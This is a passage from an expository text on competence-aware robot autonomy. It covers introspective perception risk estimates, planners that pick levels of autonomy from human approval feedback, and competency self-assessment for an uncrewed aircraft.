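Here φ is the set of features that introspective perception extracts, which describe the likely perception errors. In an invented example, the depth estimate overlooks an obstacle with probability 0.2. The robot fails 30% of the time when this happens and 1% of the time otherwise, so the total risk of failure is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 7%. A familiarity map could replace the first model, but someone would still have to record how often unfamiliar regions lead to failures.

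### Choosing how much to do alone

The lunar planner can only avoid an unfamiliar region, but some systems can also ask for help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a planner with four levels of autonomy: the robot may act unsupervised, act while a person watches, wait for a person to approve an action, or leave the action to the person. The person can approve, disapprove, override the robot or give no feedback. The planner uses past feedback to predict these responses, and it includes the burden of human help when it compares plans.

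Suppose a direct route past an astronaut takes 20 seconds but requires approval, which takes another 60. A detour takes 50 seconds and requires no approval, so the planner chooses the detour. If the operator has approved the direct route often enough for the system to allow it unsupervised, the direct route becomes the better plan. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) includes in its formal definition a profile that lists the permitted levels of autonomy for each combination of situation and action. The planner may never use any other level.

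A remote supervisor may also need information about the whole mission. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) developed an uncrewed aircraft that assesses how well it can achieve outcomes chosen by the user. In a surveillance mission with several targets, the assessment captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve those outcomes. A competency map alone can't provide this assessment, because the same unfamiliar object may threaten one mission and be irrelevant to another.

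Unlike a familiarity map, a competence-aware system needs human feedback, and it can learn only from distinctions that its description of the situation contains. If the description includes only the fact that an astronaut is present, an operator may approve an action one day and refuse it the next for a reason the system can't represent. The 2023 thesis *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* proposes using such apparent inconsistencies to refine the description. A regional competency map could supply the missing detail here by showing whether the astronaut is beside the route or on it.
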